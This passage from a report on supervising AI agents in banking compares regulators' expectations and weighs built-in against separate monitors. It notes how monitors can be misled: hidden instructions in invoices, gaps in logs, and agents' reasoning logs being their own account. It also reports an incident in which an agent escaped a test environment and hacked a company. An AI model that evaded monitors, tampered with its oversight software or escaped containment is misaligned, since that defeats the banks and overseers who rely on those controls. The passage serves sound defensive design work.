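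The FCA also expects firms to understand their reliance on a single model and to maintain fallback options. This expectation comes close to independence of design, but its purpose is to keep a service running if a supplier fails. A bank could have a second vendor's agent ready and still use a monitor that runs on the first agent's model.

The FCA warns firms against relying too heavily on language models to identify vulnerable customers without suitable tests and safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). To find customers the model missed, a firm has to examine conversations the model did not flag.

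One firm gathered independent evidence about free text by testing it with consumers. The firm had used AI to improve the wording of its replies to complaints. Before using the new version, it asked a sample of consumers whether they found it clearer, and they did. Another language model could also have rated the wording, but customers were the best source because the firm needed to know whether they understood it.

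For agents, the FCA considers continuous and conditional assurance necessary, and it wants firms to report near misses as well as significant failures. It plans to work with industry and AI developers to develop a framework that covers an agent's identity, the authority a customer has given it, and who is accountable for its actions.

According to The Paypers, a joint survey by the FCA and the Bank of England found that 86% of firms now use AI. The figure is a poor measure of agent use because it counts a firm with one drafting assistant the same as a bank whose agents make payments. It also doesn't show how many of these firms have monitors, or whether anyone has measured what the monitors miss.

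In 2023, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, brought together financial firms, industry associations and technology companies in Project MindForge. The group published a paper on generative AI in banking that November and a toolkit for managing AI risks in March 2026, as the FSB describes in its draft. The toolkit is non-binding and is meant to help firms put good practice in place.

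The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness, do not apply yet. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override an output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would not normally count as high-risk, so a bank can't rely on the Act to define how to monitor it.

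| Guidance or law | Binding? | Organisation | Design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | No, and it excludes generative AI and agents | Yes, with flexibility | Not a general requirement | Compares a model's results with outcomes |
| FSB practices (June draft) | No | Separates testing and monitoring from development | Prefers benchmarks with different methods | Prefers benchmarks with different data |
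| FCA findings (UK) | The examples are not, but the existing rules are | Gives an independent review panel as an example | Asks firms to understand reliance on one model | Gives a test with consumers as an example |
| AI Act (EU) | Yes, once the duties apply | Requires capable human oversight, not a separate unit | Not part of the oversight duties | Not part of the oversight duties |

A bank could follow everything in the organisation column and still have an agent and a monitor that misread the same invoice. The European trading rules have a similar limitation, since a risk officer can count as independent while relying on the trader's own figures.

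### Monitors inside and outside the agent's software

Supervisors mostly don't specify where a monitor should run. It can be part of the agent's runtime, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Claude Code's monitor works this way. A monitor can also run outside the agent, for example as a rule in a bank's payment system that checks every instruction before money leaves.

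The main advantage of a built-in monitor is its access to context. JPMorgan Chase lists what a firm may need to trace, including the information an agent retrieved, its use of memory, the tools it called, its plan and the event that started the task. Most of this never reaches the payment system. If the agent reads 500 customers' records to pay one invoice, the payment may be correct, and only a monitor that has access to the agent's queries would detect the problem. The FSB's draft names such unnecessary reading of records as a possible sign of misuse.

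A built-in monitor can also be faster. Checking every step of a 300-step task would add 15 seconds with a built-in monitor that takes 0.05 seconds per check, and two minutes with a separate service that takes 0.4 seconds. But the separate service would add only 0.4 seconds if it checked just the payment at the end, so speed is a weak argument against using one for the few actions that can do serious harm.

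A built-in monitor can fail together with the agent. A faulty vendor update can affect both, and an instruction hidden in an invoice may mislead both if they each read the full text. An agent with broad permissions might even interfere with the software around it. CNA reports that policymakers have become more concerned that AI systems could get around safeguards after incidents including one in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

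A separate monitor is only as independent as the information it receives. Suppose it works from a log that the agent's runtime produces, and a software fault leaves 40 of the agent's 10,000 payments out of that log. If 12 of the agent's 200 errors are among those 40 payments, even a monitor that catches every error in the log has a conditional miss rate of 6%. The bank can discover the gap by comparing the number of payments in the log with the number in its payment system, which the agent's runtime does not control.

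Logs of the agent's reasoning need similar caution. The FSB's draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point and how it interpreted success. These logs can help an auditor reconstruct what happened, but they are still the agent's own account. If a log says "the supplier confirmed the new account number", the monitor should look for the record of the call. A monitor that accepts the log entry alone is relying on the same kind of evidence as JPMorgan's valuation group did.

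A bank can use a built-in monitor to follow every step and stop an agent that strays from its task, and a separate monitor to check payments and other actions that the bank can't easily undo. The FSB's draft also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems. If the agent can only submit a payment request and a system outside its runtime has to release the money, the separate monitor will see every payment, including those the runtime failed to log.
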